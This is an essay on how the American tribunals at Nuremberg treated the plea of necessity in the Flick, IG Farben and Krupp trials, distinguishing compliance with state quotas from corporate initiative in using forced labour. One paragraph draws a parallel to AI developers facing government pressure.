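# State coercion as a defence: the Flick, Krupp and IG Farben trials and AI developers under government pressure

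## The three trials and the plea of necessity

In 1947 and 1948, American military tribunals at Nuremberg tried the heads of three German industrial groups for what their firms had done during the Second World War. Friedrich Flick controlled coal and steel companies with at least 120,000 workers. IG Farben, a chemical combine formed in 1925 by BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and several smaller firms, built a factory at Auschwitz. Krupp, of Essen, made steel and weapons. All three groups had used the forced labour of deported civilians, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates. In each trial the defendants pleaded necessity, with largely the same argument that the Nazi state had fixed their output and supplied the workers, and would have punished anyone who refused. The tribunals accepted the plea for some defendants and rejected it for others, and their reasons differed.

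### The tribunals and their law

The Allies wanted to try an industrialist at the main Nuremberg trial of 1945–46, before the International Military Tribunal. They indicted Gustav Krupp, but he turned out to be too ill and demented to stand trial. According to the historian Stephan Lindner's *A History of the I.G. Farben Trial*, a second international trial was planned for Krupp's son Alfried and a number of Farben managers but never held. The Americans instead held twelve trials of their own in Nuremberg, where they tried ministry officials, judges, generals, doctors and SS men as well as industrialists.

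The tribunals sat under Control Council Law No. 10, which the four occupying powers enacted in December 1945. The law lists deportation to slave labour as a war crime and enslavement as a crime against humanity. A person is liable for committing a crime directly, for taking "a consenting part" in it, or for being connected with plans or enterprises involving it. Penalties range from fines and loss of property to death.

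The judges were American civilians. Two of the three on the Farben bench came from state supreme courts, in Indiana and North Dakota, and the third, Paul Hebert, was dean of a law school in Louisiana. The Flick judges nevertheless insisted that their court was an international tribunal administering international law, not a court of the United States (United Nations War Crimes Commission, *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals*, vol. IX, 1949). American statutes did not bind it, but the judges kept the presumption of innocence, proof beyond reasonable doubt and the right to counsel. A petition to the American federal courts for release failed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the matter in November 1949.

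Defence counsel argued that international law applies to states and their officials, not to private businessmen. The Flick judges rejected this. International law, they wrote, "binds every citizen just as does ordinary municipal law", and an act that is criminal for an official is also criminal for a private person. They also decided to treat the judgments of the other American tribunals as advisory only. No appeal court existed to make the tribunals' rulings consistent, so three of them could hear nearly the same plea within about seven months and decide it differently.

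The Nuremberg prosecutors charged directors and managers rather than companies, so the trials did not raise the question of whether a company itself can be criminally liable under international law. Guillaume Mouralis, a historian of the trials, told Justice Info that lawyers still argue over this. The Farben judges did not treat a seat on the managing board as enough for guilt and required proof that each man had taken part in the illegal act, or had known of it and authorised or approved it.

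| | Flick | IG Farben | Krupp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 22 December 1947 | 29–30 July 1948 | 31 July 1948 |
| Defendants tried | 6 | 23 (a 24th was too ill) | 12 |
| Charges | Forced labour; plunder of occupied countries; forcing Jewish owners to give up firms; financing the SS; SS membership | Aggressive war and conspiracy; plunder; forced labour; SS membership | Aggressive war and conspiracy; plunder; forced labour |
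| Convicted for forced labour | 2: Flick and Bernhard Weiss | 5: Ambros, Bütefisch, Dürrfeld, Krauch, ter Meer | 11: all but Karl Pfirsch |
| Main sentences | Flick 7 years; Steinbrinck 5; Weiss 2½ | Ambros and Dürrfeld 8 years; ter Meer 7; Krauch and Bütefisch 6 | Alfried Krupp 12 years and forfeiture of all property; Müller and von Bülow 12 years |

Some of these figures differ from those in common reference works. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's tenth volume, which covers Farben and Krupp, dates the Krupp judgment to 30 June 1948, but the trial schedule in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal* gives 31 July, the date on the signed judgment. The Commission volume's opening summary also gives the longest Farben sentence as seven years, although its list of sentences includes two of eight years.

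The tribunals convicted nobody in the table of planning or waging aggressive war. The Krupp judges dismissed that charge in April 1948, after hearing the prosecution's evidence, and the Farben judges acquitted everyone of it at the end of the trial. The remaining charges were plunder and forced labour, along with the SS counts in Flick's case, and the plea of necessity mattered most for forced labour.

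Each sentence covered every count on which the tribunal had convicted, so comparing total sentences is a little misleading. Flick's seven years were for plunder and giving money to the SS as well as for forced labour. It is fairer to compare men convicted only over forced labour. Weiss, Flick's nephew and assistant, got two and a half years. In the Farben trial, Krauch and Bütefisch got six years each, and Ambros and Dürrfeld got eight. Friedrich von Bülow, who headed Krupp's plant police, got twelve. These sentences vary widely for one offence under one law, but the conduct differed as well as the judges, so the range is not a clean measure of how each tribunal viewed compulsion.

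Few people were satisfied with the result. Former Farben managers complained of victors' justice. Josiah DuBois, who had led the prosecution against them, wrote that the sentences were "light enough to please a chicken thief". Lindner also quotes Telford Taylor, the American chief prosecutor, who thought the evidence against Farben was the strongest in any of the industrialist trials but complained that it had made little impression on two of the judges.

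### How the Reich supplied labour

The plea makes sense only against the system that put forced workers into German factories. The Flick judgment contains a clear account of it.

In the middle of the war, a German steelworks had a production quota set by the Reich authorities and faced penalties if it fell short. There were too few German workers to fill the quota, so the managers told the government labour office that they needed people. The office allocated them foreign civilians, some of whom had volunteered, along with prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates. As the United Nations War Crimes Commission summarises the evidence, managers had no other way of getting workers, and no plant could effectively object to the ones it got.

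The army ran the camps for workers who were prisoners of war, and the SS ran those for concentration camp inmates, often close to the plant. The plant management appointed the guards for foreign civilian workers, subject to the approval of the state police. The managers of Flick's plants could enter the army and SS camps only with permission from the people in charge. At Gröditz, one of those plants, the SS took away sick inmates to kill them, and the plant manager tried to stop this but failed.

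This finding comes from one tribunal and concerns one group of firms. The Commission had no time to read the full evidence and based its summary on the judgment, so the summary does not independently confirm the finding. The Krupp judges heard about the same kind of quotas, fixed by Albert Speer's ministry, but found that the firm was keen to have the workers.

The state set the quota and chose the workers, but the firm's own managers sent the notification that the plant needed labour. That notification is hard to judge, because managers could send it reluctantly or eagerly, and could ask for only as many people as the quota required or seek a bigger quota and more people to meet it. The allocation system itself does not show which a given manager did, so a tribunal had to find out from letters, minutes and testimony.

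### Orders, necessity and duress

Lawyers distinguish three excuses that were easy to run together at Nuremberg.

Superior orders is the plea that a government or a superior ordered the act, as when a soldier who shot a prisoner says his captain told him to. Under Article II(4)(b) of Law No. 10, the fact that a person acted on such an order "does not free him from responsibility for a crime". A court may consider the order only when it sets the punishment.

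Duress is the plea that the person acted under someone else's threat, usually of death or serious injury. The American tribunal that tried the leaders of the SS killing squads gave the standard example, a man who has to pull a lethal lever "with a loaded pistol at his head". The judges thought no court would punish him. Section 52 of the German criminal code similarly excused an act that a person committed under irresistible force, or under a threat of present danger to the life or limb of himself or his relatives, if he could not otherwise avert the danger.

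Necessity, in its older and narrower sense, needs no villain. Two shipwrecked people cling to a piece of wreckage that will carry only one of them, and one pushes the other off. For the general rule, both the Flick and the Krupp judges turned to *Wharton's Criminal Law*, an American treatise, which sets three conditions:

- the accused acted to avoid "an evil both serious and irreparable";
- there was "no other adequate means of escape";
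- "the remedy was not disproportioned to the evil".

For a director who used forced labour, the first condition depends on what the Reich would have done to him had he refused. The second depends on whether he could have stalled, asked for fewer workers or resigned. The third requires weighing his own loss against the suffering of the people in the camp next to his plant. The conditions were not written with a steel company in mind, and the Krupp judges remarked that, as far as they could discover with the books they had, applying the rule to industrialists in this position was "novel".

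The tribunals' vocabulary does not match the modern one. What they called necessity was mostly a claim about threats from the state, which a lawyer today would file under duress. The editor of the United Nations War Crimes Commission's reports, a Mr Brand, noticed the muddle at the time. In his view the facts that the industrialists alleged amounted to what earlier volumes had usually called superior orders, while the passages from *Wharton* seemed to him to concern duress. (Military necessity, the claim that conditions in battle justified what an army did, is a different plea again.)

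The label mattered because superior orders could at best shorten a sentence, whereas necessity meant acquittal if the evidence supported it. Brand suspected that defence counsel relied on necessity for this reason. The Flick prosecutors argued that the defendants could not claim superior orders even in mitigation, because they were neither soldiers nor officials. They also rejected the plea of necessity, saying that the men had faced no "clear and present danger".

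The obvious objection to allowing a plea of necessity was that a defendant could avoid Article II(4)(b), under which a government order was no defence, by adding that he had been afraid to disobey. The Farben judges answered this objection from the main Nuremberg judgment. The International Military Tribunal had worked under a nearly identical rule, and it wrote that the true test was "not the existence of the order, but whether moral choice was in fact possible". The Farben judges took this to mean that an order excuses a person completely when it leaves him no moral choice except to comply. The Flick judges reached a similar conclusion more directly, holding that Article II(4)(b) was never meant to take away the defence of necessity.

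The argument relies heavily on one sentence in the main judgment. The passage was about a soldier ordered to kill or torture, and it explained why such orders had never been a defence. It did not have to be read as a full excuse for company directors. That reading is defensible, since it would be strange to punish a man for an act he truly could not avoid, but the sentence does not settle how much fear, or fear of what, removes a moral choice.

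It is also hard to establish what a director feared if he will not talk about it. None of the Krupp defendants testified in his own defence. According to Mazal Library, this happened in no other American trial at Nuremberg. Seven did testify, but only to support a claim that their pre-trial affidavits had been involuntary.

### Clemency, and the question's return

The American military governor reviewed the sentences first, and by August 1949 he had done so in eleven of the twelve cases (Taylor, Office, Chief of Counsel for War Crimes, 1949). The large reductions came under John McCloy, who became US High Commissioner for Germany that year. On 31 January 1951 McCloy cut the sentences of the Krupp directors still in prison to time served and cancelled the forfeiture of Alfried Krupp's property. Krupp left prison within days, having served a little under six years of his twelve-year sentence.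 Flick had been free since 1950.

In the Justice Info interview, Mouralis connects the releases to the Cold War, when the Allies wanted West Germany's economy rebuilt and the country firmly in the Western camp. He says most of the convicted industrialists got their old positions back. McCloy shortened the sentences but left the convictions in place, so the judgments kept whatever legal authority they have, though they became a considerably weaker warning to other directors.

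AI developers now face a version of the same question. A few private companies make the most capable models, and governments want them for military and intelligence work, sometimes on terms the companies dislike. A government may press a developer to build a new capability, lift usage restrictions, or hand over a model. The United States' legal means of applying pressure include the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require firms to accept defence orders and fill them first. The question became a practical one when Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's terms. A developer that gives way may want to plead, in court or only in public, that the state left it no choice. The Nuremberg judges ruled on that plea from company directors, although the state that made demands of those directors also had a secret police to enforce them.

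## Flick and IG Farben: compliance excused, initiative punished

The Flick tribunal acquitted four of the six defendants of forced labour charges because it accepted that the Nazi state had left them no choice. The four were Otto Steinbrinck, Flick's chief assistant until the end of 1939; Odilo Burkart and Konrad Kaletsch, who helped run the group from its Berlin office; and Hermann Terberger, a director of a steel subsidiary in Bavaria. The tribunal convicted Flick and Weiss, who had offered the same defence. Seven months later, the IG Farben tribunal turned this reasoning into a general rule that a director could plead necessity if he had done what the state required, but not if he had done more.

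### Why the Flick judges accepted the plea

The judges agreed with the prosecution that the Reich's labour programme was criminal. What remained, in their view, was whether a man was guilty if he had employed its victims under compulsion. The prosecutors pointed out that the main Nuremberg tribunal had convicted two ministers, Albert Speer and Walther Funk, over their part in the programme. The Flick judges found this a poor comparison, because Speer and Funk had been among the senior officials responsible for the programme, whereas the Flick directors had received workers from it. (Speer also turned up at the Flick trial as a defence witness. Extracts from his testimony appear in Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Slave Labor*, the official selection of evidence on this charge.)

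The judges also counted it in the directors' favour that they had no control over the camps and spent most of their time in Berlin. Steinbrinck's case was harder because he dealt with the labour programme as an official, serving the government during the war as commissioner for steel, and later for coal, in occupied western Europe. The judges noted that the programme was running long before he took these posts, that he could not choose which of its policies to carry out, and that he had treated workers humanely.

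They also found that an objection from a director would have been futile, given how the labour offices worked, and dangerous. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the evidence showed that the authorities treated anything that might slow the war economy as sabotage and punished it severely, sometimes with death. Decrees and proclamations kept reminding the public of the threat, and people frequently suffered for infractions. The prosecution conceded that the defendants had been right to fear drastic action against anyone who refused to submit to the programme.

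The judges answered the prosecutors' point about "clear and present danger" by saying that the Reich, with its "hordes of enforcement officials and secret police", was always "present" and ready to punish anyone who seemed to obstruct its decrees. This stretches the phrase a little, because a danger is normally present when a particular person is about to be harmed, but the judges meant that the people who could do the harm were everywhere.

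The judges explained only briefly why Article II(4)(b), the rule on government orders, did not bar the plea of necessity. They wrote that if they disallowed the plea, people might reproach them for "wreaking vengeance rather than administering justice". English and American courts widely accepted necessity as a defence. *Wharton's Criminal Law* also gave a principle behind the defence, that nobody is guilty of a crime without the will to commit it. When necessity forces a man to act, "his will does not go along with the act".

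The judges did not explain how this fits the article, but it does fit, because a person who is free to refuse an order alone may not be free to refuse one backed by a threat of death. The prosecutors had also weakened their position by arguing that these defendants could not claim superior orders, which made it awkward to use a rule about orders to stop them from pleading something else.

The reasoning is weakest on proportion, the last of *Wharton*'s three conditions. The judges quoted the condition but did not weigh a director's danger against the suffering of the people his plant used. They relied instead on another passage in *Wharton*, according to which the law of necessity "is not likely to be well furnished with precise rules". Proportion may have seemed less pressing to them because they found that the group's managers had generally tried to provide decent housing and extra food,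 and that some workers had publicly thanked the managers after liberation.

Even so, the case for leniency is serious. On the judges' findings, a director who refused would have risked his life without sparing any workers, since the state would have kept allocating them. Criminal law does not usually require people to risk their lives, especially when doing so would help nobody. A court that punished a director for complying would have had to say what he should have done instead.

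### The freight cars

The coercion defence failed for Weiss and Flick because of what they did at a railway-car factory. Weiss, Flick's nephew, had joined the Berlin office after Steinbrinck left it. He supervised the group's hard-coal mines and finishing plants, including the Linke-Hofmann works in Breslau (now Wrocław, Poland). With Flick's knowledge and approval, Weiss sought and obtained a larger freight-car quota for the works. He also took a leading part in getting a large number of Russian prisoners of war to build the cars.

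The judges found that these steps had started "not in governmental circles but in the plant management". Their admitted purpose was to keep the factory as close to full capacity as possible, and fear played no part. The reasoning that had cleared the other four therefore did not apply. The state had not demanded the extra cars, so the firm could not claim that the state had forced it to find workers to build them.

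Weiss disputed the facts. In the trial record published as Nuernberg Military Tribunal, his lawyer says that Weiss had always described obtaining the prisoners as the plant's own affair. The lawyer also complained that the evidence was thin because a representative sent into the Russian zone for documents had found almost nothing usable. On the law, he argued that the Geneva Convention barred prisoners from making arms or transporting war material, but not from building vehicles. In a passage in Mazal Library, he claims not to know which rule the prosecution thought the works had broken. The judges classed the freight cars as military equipment under the Hague rules on land warfare.

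In testimony printed in Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Weiss described a letter in which a Mr Buskühl told Berlin that Russian prisoners could hardly be used in the mines, because typhus had broken out at a pit that tried it. The letter horrified and surprised Weiss, since the Linke-Hofmann managers had told him they were very pleased with their Russians. The managers had deloused the men, had them medically examined, put them to bed and fed them well for a week before starting them on work. Flick wrote "The contrary in Breslau" in the margin of Buskühl's letter and asked Weiss to pass the advice on.

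Nobody could find the Linke-Hofmann report that Weiss described. If his account is right, the prisoners fared much better in Breslau than in many other places, but good treatment could not restore the plea of necessity, which depended on why the firm had taken the men. The exchange also shows Flick and Weiss taking a practical interest in how to get useful work out of prisoners, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only submitted.

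The line between the state's quota and the firm's initiative was less clear than it appears in the judgment. A Dr Putze of the Linke-Hofmann works sat on the official committee for rail vehicles, and according to testimony in Mazal Library, the Breslau plant did most of the design for the lightweight wartime freight car. Weiss said under cross-examination that Putze had quite a reputation in Speer's ministry (Mazal Library). The works was therefore not simply carrying out the state's programme, since its own man had helped to shape it. This hurts the defence here, but it would be just as relevant to any firm that claimed only to have filled its quota.

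The judges treated the police state as relevant even to the two men they convicted. They said that Flick and Weiss had lost the "complete" defence of necessity, which left room for mitigation. They also acknowledged that the war effort had required everyone to produce as much as possible. Weiss's sentence of two and a half years ran from June 1946, according to Mazal Library, so he had less than a year left to serve on the day of judgment.

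### The payments to Himmler's circle

The same judges rejected outright the defence that Flick and Steinbrinck had been compelled to give money to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Both men belonged to a group of about forty bankers, industrialists, officials and SS officers known as Himmler's Circle of Friends. The group formed in 1932 around Wilhelm Keppler, whom businessmen expected to become Hitler's chief economic adviser. Steinbrinck joined that year and Flick about three years later.

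In 1936 Himmler took members on a tour of the Dachau concentration camp. They saw no atrocities, though Flick came away thinking it was not a pleasant place. Keppler then asked the members for money, telling them that Himmler would spend it on cultural hobbies and on emergencies for which he had no budget. In the early letters asking for gifts, the only stated use was "special purposes". The circle raised more than a million Reichsmarks a year until 1944.

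Flick testified that he had regarded his membership as a kind of insurance. The word implies a choice, because a person who buys insurance has decided that the protection is worth paying for. The judges found no evidence of the sort of compulsion that the defendants had pleaded over forced labour. They also had the example of members who had left the circle "and were nevertheless still alive", in the words of the United Nations War Crimes Commission. None of them was as prominent as Flick or Steinbrinck, so the comparison was imperfect, but it was better evidence of the consequences of refusal than anything the judges cited about labour.

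The prosecutors could not prove that any particular payment had financed a crime. The judges convicted both men anyway, holding that someone who knowingly supports a criminal organisation with money and influence is at least an accessory to its crimes. The payments had started before those crimes were widely known, but continued long afterwards. In the sentencing passage that Mazal Library reproduces, the judges wrote that the two had played "but a small part" in the SS's criminal programme and that there was "no doubt of guilt".

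The judges still gave them lighter sentences because of their fear. Flick had given large sums to Paul von Hindenburg's campaign against Hitler in the 1932 presidential election, and he knew that someone was tapping his telephone. He also knew in advance of the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler and sheltered one of the conspirators. Flick had as much reason to be nervous as anyone in German industry, but the judges did not accept that this had compelled him to pay.

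The judges accepted that the police state had compelled Steinbrinck to take part in the labour programme, but not that it had compelled him to support the SS. So the Flick judgment requires a connection between the danger and the particular act, and does not excuse everything done under a dictatorship.

### The rule in the IG Farben judgment

The IG Farben case involved a much bigger company. According to US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *The IG Farben Trial* (1948), Farben held stakes in about 400 German firms and employed 187,700 people in 1942. Many of its plants used forced workers. The prosecution alleged that Farben's directors had embraced the Reich's slave-labour programme, not that the company had invented one. The directors pleaded necessity on the same grounds as the Flick defendants.

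Two of the three judges accepted this for most of the company. They considered what chance the defendants had of evading the labour regulations, and what would have happened to them if they had tried, relying on the main Nuremberg judgment's description of the dictatorship. They concluded that an executive who defiantly refused to meet the production schedule, or to use slave labour for it, would have faced a charge of "treasonous sabotage" and swift retaliation. They also mentioned credible evidence that Hitler would have welcomed a chance to make an example of a Farben leader.

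The IG Farben judges read the phrase "moral choice" in the main Nuremberg judgment as allowing a complete defence. They found the facts in Flick "strikingly similar" and adopted its result, including its treatment of the freight cars. In their account, printed in Nuernberg Military Tribunal, the decisive point against Weiss and Flick was that their freight-car production went beyond the government's quota.

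Their other precedent was the case of Hermann Röchling, a steel industrialist whom a tribunal in the French occupation zone convicted on 30 June 1948. He had accepted official control of steel plants in occupied France, and the tribunal said he had become a "dictator for iron and steel". He had also pressed Berlin to use more forced labour. In one memorandum he proposed drafting Belgians aged 18 to 25, which would have supplied about 200,000 people, and he asked for Russian boys of about 16 to work in the iron industry.

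The French tribunal also convicted two directors of Röchling's plant, von Gemmingen and Rodenhauser. They had organised a summary court there, by agreement with the Gestapo, to punish forced workers. The tribunal acquitted Ernst Röchling and Albert Maier because it lacked proof that either had shown initiative in the labour programme.

The majority took this as support for separating compliance from initiative, but it is weaker support than Flick. Their account does not suggest that the French judges ruled on necessity, and it was the majority who added the conclusion that the plea could not have succeeded for the convicted men. The judgment was also only a month old, and an appeal was still to come.

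From the main judgment, Flick and Röchling the majority drew a rule. A government order or decree excuses a person only if it operates to "deprive the one to whom it is directed of a moral choice". Even then, he cannot rely on it in any of these circumstances:

1. he was himself responsible for the existence or execution of the order;
2. his participation went beyond what the order required;
3. his participation resulted from his own initiative.

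Röchling's memoranda clearly show him helping to bring the orders about. The freight cars show a firm both exceeding its orders and acting on its own initiative, which often overlap.

Read literally, the word "execution" would deny the plea to anyone who carried out an order, and they are the only people who need it. The majority cannot have meant this, because they acquitted plant managers who had put the labour regulations into effect. Presumably they meant people responsible for running the programme, as Speer was.

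The Farben rule is also stricter than Flick in one respect, because initiative alone defeats the plea. The Flick judges mentioned initiative together with motive, noting that Weiss had acted to keep a factory busy and not because he was afraid. Under the Farben rule, a director who volunteered for extra work to keep the regime friendly would lose the plea even if he was terrified.

### Auschwitz and the mines

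The majority found initiative of this kind in one large project. In November 1940 the Reich economics ministry approved a fourth plant for buna, a synthetic rubber, and instructed Farben to find a site in Silesia. Otto Ambros, Farben's rubber expert, recommended Auschwitz, which had coal, water and raw materials nearby and was safe from air attack from the west. It also had a concentration camp. The evidence about how much the camp had influenced the choice was "sharply conflicting". The majority concluded that the camp may not have been the deciding factor but was an important one, and that Farben planned from the beginning to use the camp's prisoners.

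According to the firm's records, Walther Dürrfeld, the chief engineer, and Heinrich Bütefisch, who was responsible for the fuel plant on the same site, discussed the use of prisoners with Karl Wolff, the chief of Himmler's personal staff. In March 1941 Dürrfeld told a building conference that the SS had promised 700 prisoners. By October the camp had supplied 1,300 of the 2,700 men on the site. Later reports mention Polish forced labourers, Russian workers and prisoners of war.

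In the winter of 1941–42, many prisoners had too little food and clothing for the heavy work. The SS sent many of those who became too weak to Birkenau, where it killed them in gas chambers. In 1942, Farben instigated and paid for a separate camp at Monowitz, across the road from the site. The majority thought it somewhat better than the main camp, but food, clothing and sometimes housing were still inadequate, and the SS still took away prisoners who could no longer work.

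The majority found that Farben did not prefer forced labour to free labour or set out to treat forced workers inhumanely. It provided hot soup at noon and some extra clothing. But when it could not get free workers, it went looking for prisoners and forced labourers. In the judgment, a director showed initiative, and so lost the plea, if he had gone out to obtain slave labour for a project the state had not forced on him, whether or not he liked using it.

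The most damaging evidence came from Fritz ter Meer, Farben's technical leader and Ambros's superior, who had visited the site in October 1941 with Rudolf Höss, the camp commandant. Ter Meer said Höss was "in no way favorable" to sending prisoners to the Farben works because he wanted them to work inside the camp, although Dürrfeld had earlier reported that Höss was very willing to help. Ter Meer's account made it hard to argue that the SS had forced Farben to take prisoners, and the majority concluded, "These workers were not forced upon Farben."

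Farben also acquired control of two coal mines, Fürstengrube and Janina, to supply the plant. The majority inferred that the company knew it could not run them with volunteers. British prisoners of war at Janina resisted so stubbornly that they were withdrawn in late 1943. Höss and Dürrfeld had toured the mines that July and agreed to replace the British prisoners with concentration camp inmates. The SS estimated it could fit 300 inmates at Janina where 150 British prisoners had lived.

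The majority called Auschwitz and the mines "wholly private projects", in which Farben officials had considerable freedom. They convicted Ambros, Bütefisch and Dürrfeld as the men directly responsible. They also convicted ter Meer because he had the greatest authority over the new construction, and they did not believe that Ambros had briefed him on everything except labour. They did not find that he had approved of any abuse.

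Carl Krauch's position was different because he held a government post as plenipotentiary for chemical production. He assessed chemical plants' requests for workers and helped to distribute the people the state had rounded up. The majority did not think he had taken an important part in the original deportations, or that he knew of mistreatment at the plants. But in January 1944 he had written to the head of the planning board defending "the initiative displayed by my staff in the procurement of labor", which he called a virtue. The letter made a plea of compulsion unlikely to succeed, and the majority held that he was a willing participant in enslavement.

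### The eighteen acquittals

The tribunal acquitted the other eighteen defendants of this charge. Eight of them ran important plants, knew that those plants employed forced workers, and sat with Ambros and ter Meer on Farben's technical committee. The majority found that these eight had acquiesced under pressure and had little room for initiative, because the state regulated everything from working hours to food and armament inspectors supervised the plants in detail. In March 1942 Hitler had ordered plant leaders to put the needs of the war economy first and threatened any who failed with "unrelenting, most severe punishment".

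What these eight knew about Auschwitz was harder to excuse, because the committee had voted money for construction and housing there. Ernst Struss, the director of its office, said that the members "certainly knew" that Farben employed concentration camp inmates. He also said that the committee had approved credits to house 160,000 foreign workers across the company. The majority distinguished knowing about forced labour from knowing that Ambros had sought it out. It reasoned that each manager looked after his own plant and was entitled to assume that his colleagues were only obeying orders.

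Seven more defendants sat on the managing board but did not run a plant. The majority of the judges accepted that these seven also knew of the forced labour, but found no proof that any of them had recruited or allocated workers. The remaining three defendants were not on the board, and no substantial evidence connected them with the charge.

### A climate of terror in place of a threat

One objection to both judgments is that the judges described a climate of fear in Germany without identifying a threat to these particular defendants. Neither tribunal named an industrialist whom the state had punished for turning down forced workers. The Farben majority quoted passages from the main judgment on the suspension of constitutional rights after the Reichstag fire, the subjection of the courts, the ban on criticism and the murder of Hitler's opponents. These passages show that Germany was a dictatorship,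 but not what happened to a chemical company that asked for fewer workers.

The tribunals had several reasons to excuse compliance. The labour regulations carried heavy penalties, including the concentration camp and death, and Hitler's order of March 1942 addressed plant leaders directly, so a manager could understand the threat without police present. Under the tribunals' rules of procedure, the main judgment's findings also counted as proof unless someone produced substantial new evidence against them. Above all, the prosecution had to prove guilt, and a reasonable doubt was enough to acquit. The majority did not claim to know that retaliation was certain, but wrote that they were "not prepared to say that these defendants did not speak the truth".

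This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger was invented, but it is weaker on whether the defendants had another way out. The majority had asked what chance they had of evading the regulations, but considered only defiant refusal, not delay, half-hearted cooperation or resignation. Some of the tribunals' own findings suggest that these options were worth considering. Steinbrinck resigned as steel commissioner in 1942 after quarrelling with other administrators, and kept his coal post until 1944. At Farben's Bitterfeld plant, the management protested when the Gestapo decided to hang five Russians in public, and withheld its cooperation "at no little risk". The judges recorded no punishment in either case. Neither Steinbrinck nor the Bitterfeld management was refusing to use forced labour, so these incidents prove little by themselves. What historians have since found out about firms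 that did refuse is better evidence.

### Asking for workers

The other objection is that the tribunals treated the same act as compelled at one plant and voluntary at another. The judges excused a manager at an ordinary Flick steelworks who told the labour office that he needed workers, but sent Weiss to prison for getting workers for Linke-Hofmann. The majority wrote that Farben's Auschwitz workers came "through the Reich Labor Office at Farben's request", which would equally describe many of the workers at its other plants.

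Both tribunals would reply that the reason for the request matters more than the request itself. If the state set a quota that a plant could not meet without more workers, the quota led to the request. If the firm had asked for the bigger quota, or had chosen to build something new, it had caused its own shortage of workers. A useful test is whether the plant would still have needed the workers if its directors had done only what the state demanded. For the extra freight cars, the answer is fairly clearly no.

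Auschwitz is a less clear case because there was government pressure behind the project. The Reich wanted a fourth buna plant and had told Farben to put it in Silesia. The majority replied that nobody had compelled Farben to choose that site or to build there. The company owned and financed the plant, and meant to run it for profit in peacetime. Its officials had also negotiated with the SS and paid for a camp, which went well beyond filling in a form for the labour office. These differences justify the five convictions.

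They do less to justify the acquittals. The majority said they had considered the evidence of initiative at the other plants and found it insufficient, but they did so "without reviewing each item of evidence in detail", which makes the finding difficult to check. The majority also assumed that the state had set the quotas at those plants. Krauch, a Farben man who held a government post, had helped to plan the chemical industry's production and allocate its labour. The majority held this against Krauch personally, but did not consider whether it made the quotas partly Farben's own.

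## Krupp and Judge Hebert: willing partners were not coerced

The Krupp tribunal gave its judgment on 31 July 1948, a day after the IG Farben tribunal finished, and rejected the plea of necessity for all eleven men it convicted over forced labour. The judges agreed that an industrialist could in principle plead necessity, and they did not say the Flick tribunal had been wrong. They rejected the plea because the Krupp men had wanted the workers, so fear could not explain why they took them. Judge Paul Hebert of the Farben tribunal dissented from its acquittals for much the same reason, and he also thought the law did not allow the plea at all.

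### The steps in the Krupp judgment

The Krupp defendants made the same plea as Flick's directors. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, they said they could not have met their quotas without forced workers and would have suffered "dire consequences" if they had refused them.

The judges dealt first with the burden of proof. Necessity is a plea of confession and avoidance, in which the accused admits the act but gives a reason why he should not be found guilty. According to the account in Nuernberg Military Tribunal, the prosecutors must still prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, but they do not have to disprove possible excuses in advance. The accused must raise the excuse and bring evidence for it, but he does not have to prove it, since he should go free if the evidence as a whole leaves a reasonable doubt about his guilt. Heller (2011), in *The Nuremberg Military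 Tribunals and the origins of International Criminal Law*, found that no other American tribunal discussed who bore this burden.

This is not a harsh standard, and a reasonable doubt had also been enough for the Farben majority. But the Krupp defendants were badly placed to meet it, because none of them had testified in his own defence and the next step in the reasoning depended on what each man had believed.

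The judges compared necessity with self-defence. They quoted the German jurist Berner, who thought that nobody could decide whether a man had gone too far in defending himself without considering his individual character. They applied the same approach to necessity, so a court must ask what the particular defendant honestly believed. *United States v Krupp* (1948), the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report on the case, reproduces the passage.

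The judges applied a subjective test, which required "an actual bona fide belief in danger by the particular individual". This would help a nervous manager who wrongly thought that the Gestapo was about to arrest him, but it would not excuse a defendant who was in real danger and did not believe it. According to Heller, the tribunal that tried the German High Command was stricter, and also asked whether a reasonable man would have thought himself in imminent physical danger.

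The judges then assumed, for the sake of argument, that the Third Reich was as tyrannical as the defence claimed. The Flick and Farben tribunals had relied heavily on the general terror to conclude that directors who complied had no choice. The Krupp judges instead held that the terror mattered only if it had affected the will of the accused so that it compelled him "to do what otherwise he would not have done".

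The Flick judges had relied on Lord Mansfield, an English judge, who said in *Stratton's Case* that a forced man's will does not go along with his act. The Krupp judges reasoned from the same principle that if a man's will does go along with his act, nothing has forced him. They wrote that there is no necessity when his will "coincides with the will of those from whom the alleged compulsion emanates", and they found that this was true of the Krupp defendants.

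The Krupp judges could therefore distinguish Flick on its facts. Apart from the freight cars, the Flick tribunal had found that its defendants "were not desirous of employing foreign labour or prisoners of war". The Krupp judges thought the evidence left no doubt that Krupp had wanted to employ them.

### The evidence that Krupp wanted the workers

The judges wrote of the firm's "ardent desire to employ forced labour". The evidence about France does not fit well with defence counsel's claim, in their opening statement extracted in Nuernberg Military Tribunal, that the state had assigned foreign workers to the plant without any request from it. Heinrich Lehmann, a defendant who dealt with labour allocation, sent subordinates to occupied countries to get workers and went to Paris himself in 1942 to negotiate over group recruitment. In October another employee, Hennig, went to France to help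 select drafted people for Krupp. The Cast Steel Factory in Essen had 293 French workers that month and 5,811 the following March, according to Nuernberg Military Tribunal.

In September 1942 Krupp also complained to an office in Amsterdam that many Dutch workers had not come back from leave. According to Nuernberg Military Tribunal, the letter asked the office to return them, by conscription if necessary. Some other Dutch workers who had refused to sign contracts were held in a Gestapo camp in Holland before guards took them to Germany, and many of them later worked for Krupp.

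Some of this evidence can be read differently. A manager afraid of missing his quota might also have sent someone to Paris and been just as annoyed when workers failed to return from leave. His efforts to find workers do not by themselves show that he would have used forced labour without the pressure.

The treatment of the workers is harder to explain by production quotas. Krupp decided what work a group of girls from a concentration camp did and how much, and its supervisors gave the SS instructions for punishing them. At Rolling Mill II the girls could not use the German staff's air-raid shelter, except on a few nights when fewer people were at work, and it is difficult to see how a quota could have required this. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, the girls' mistreatment was common knowledge in the firm.

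The firm also had standing with the regime. One of the judges wrote in a separate opinion, excerpted in Nuernberg Military Tribunal, that the firm's ties with the Army and Navy High Commands amounted to "a veritable alliance". An ally can still be afraid, but the phrase describes a firm with some bargaining power.

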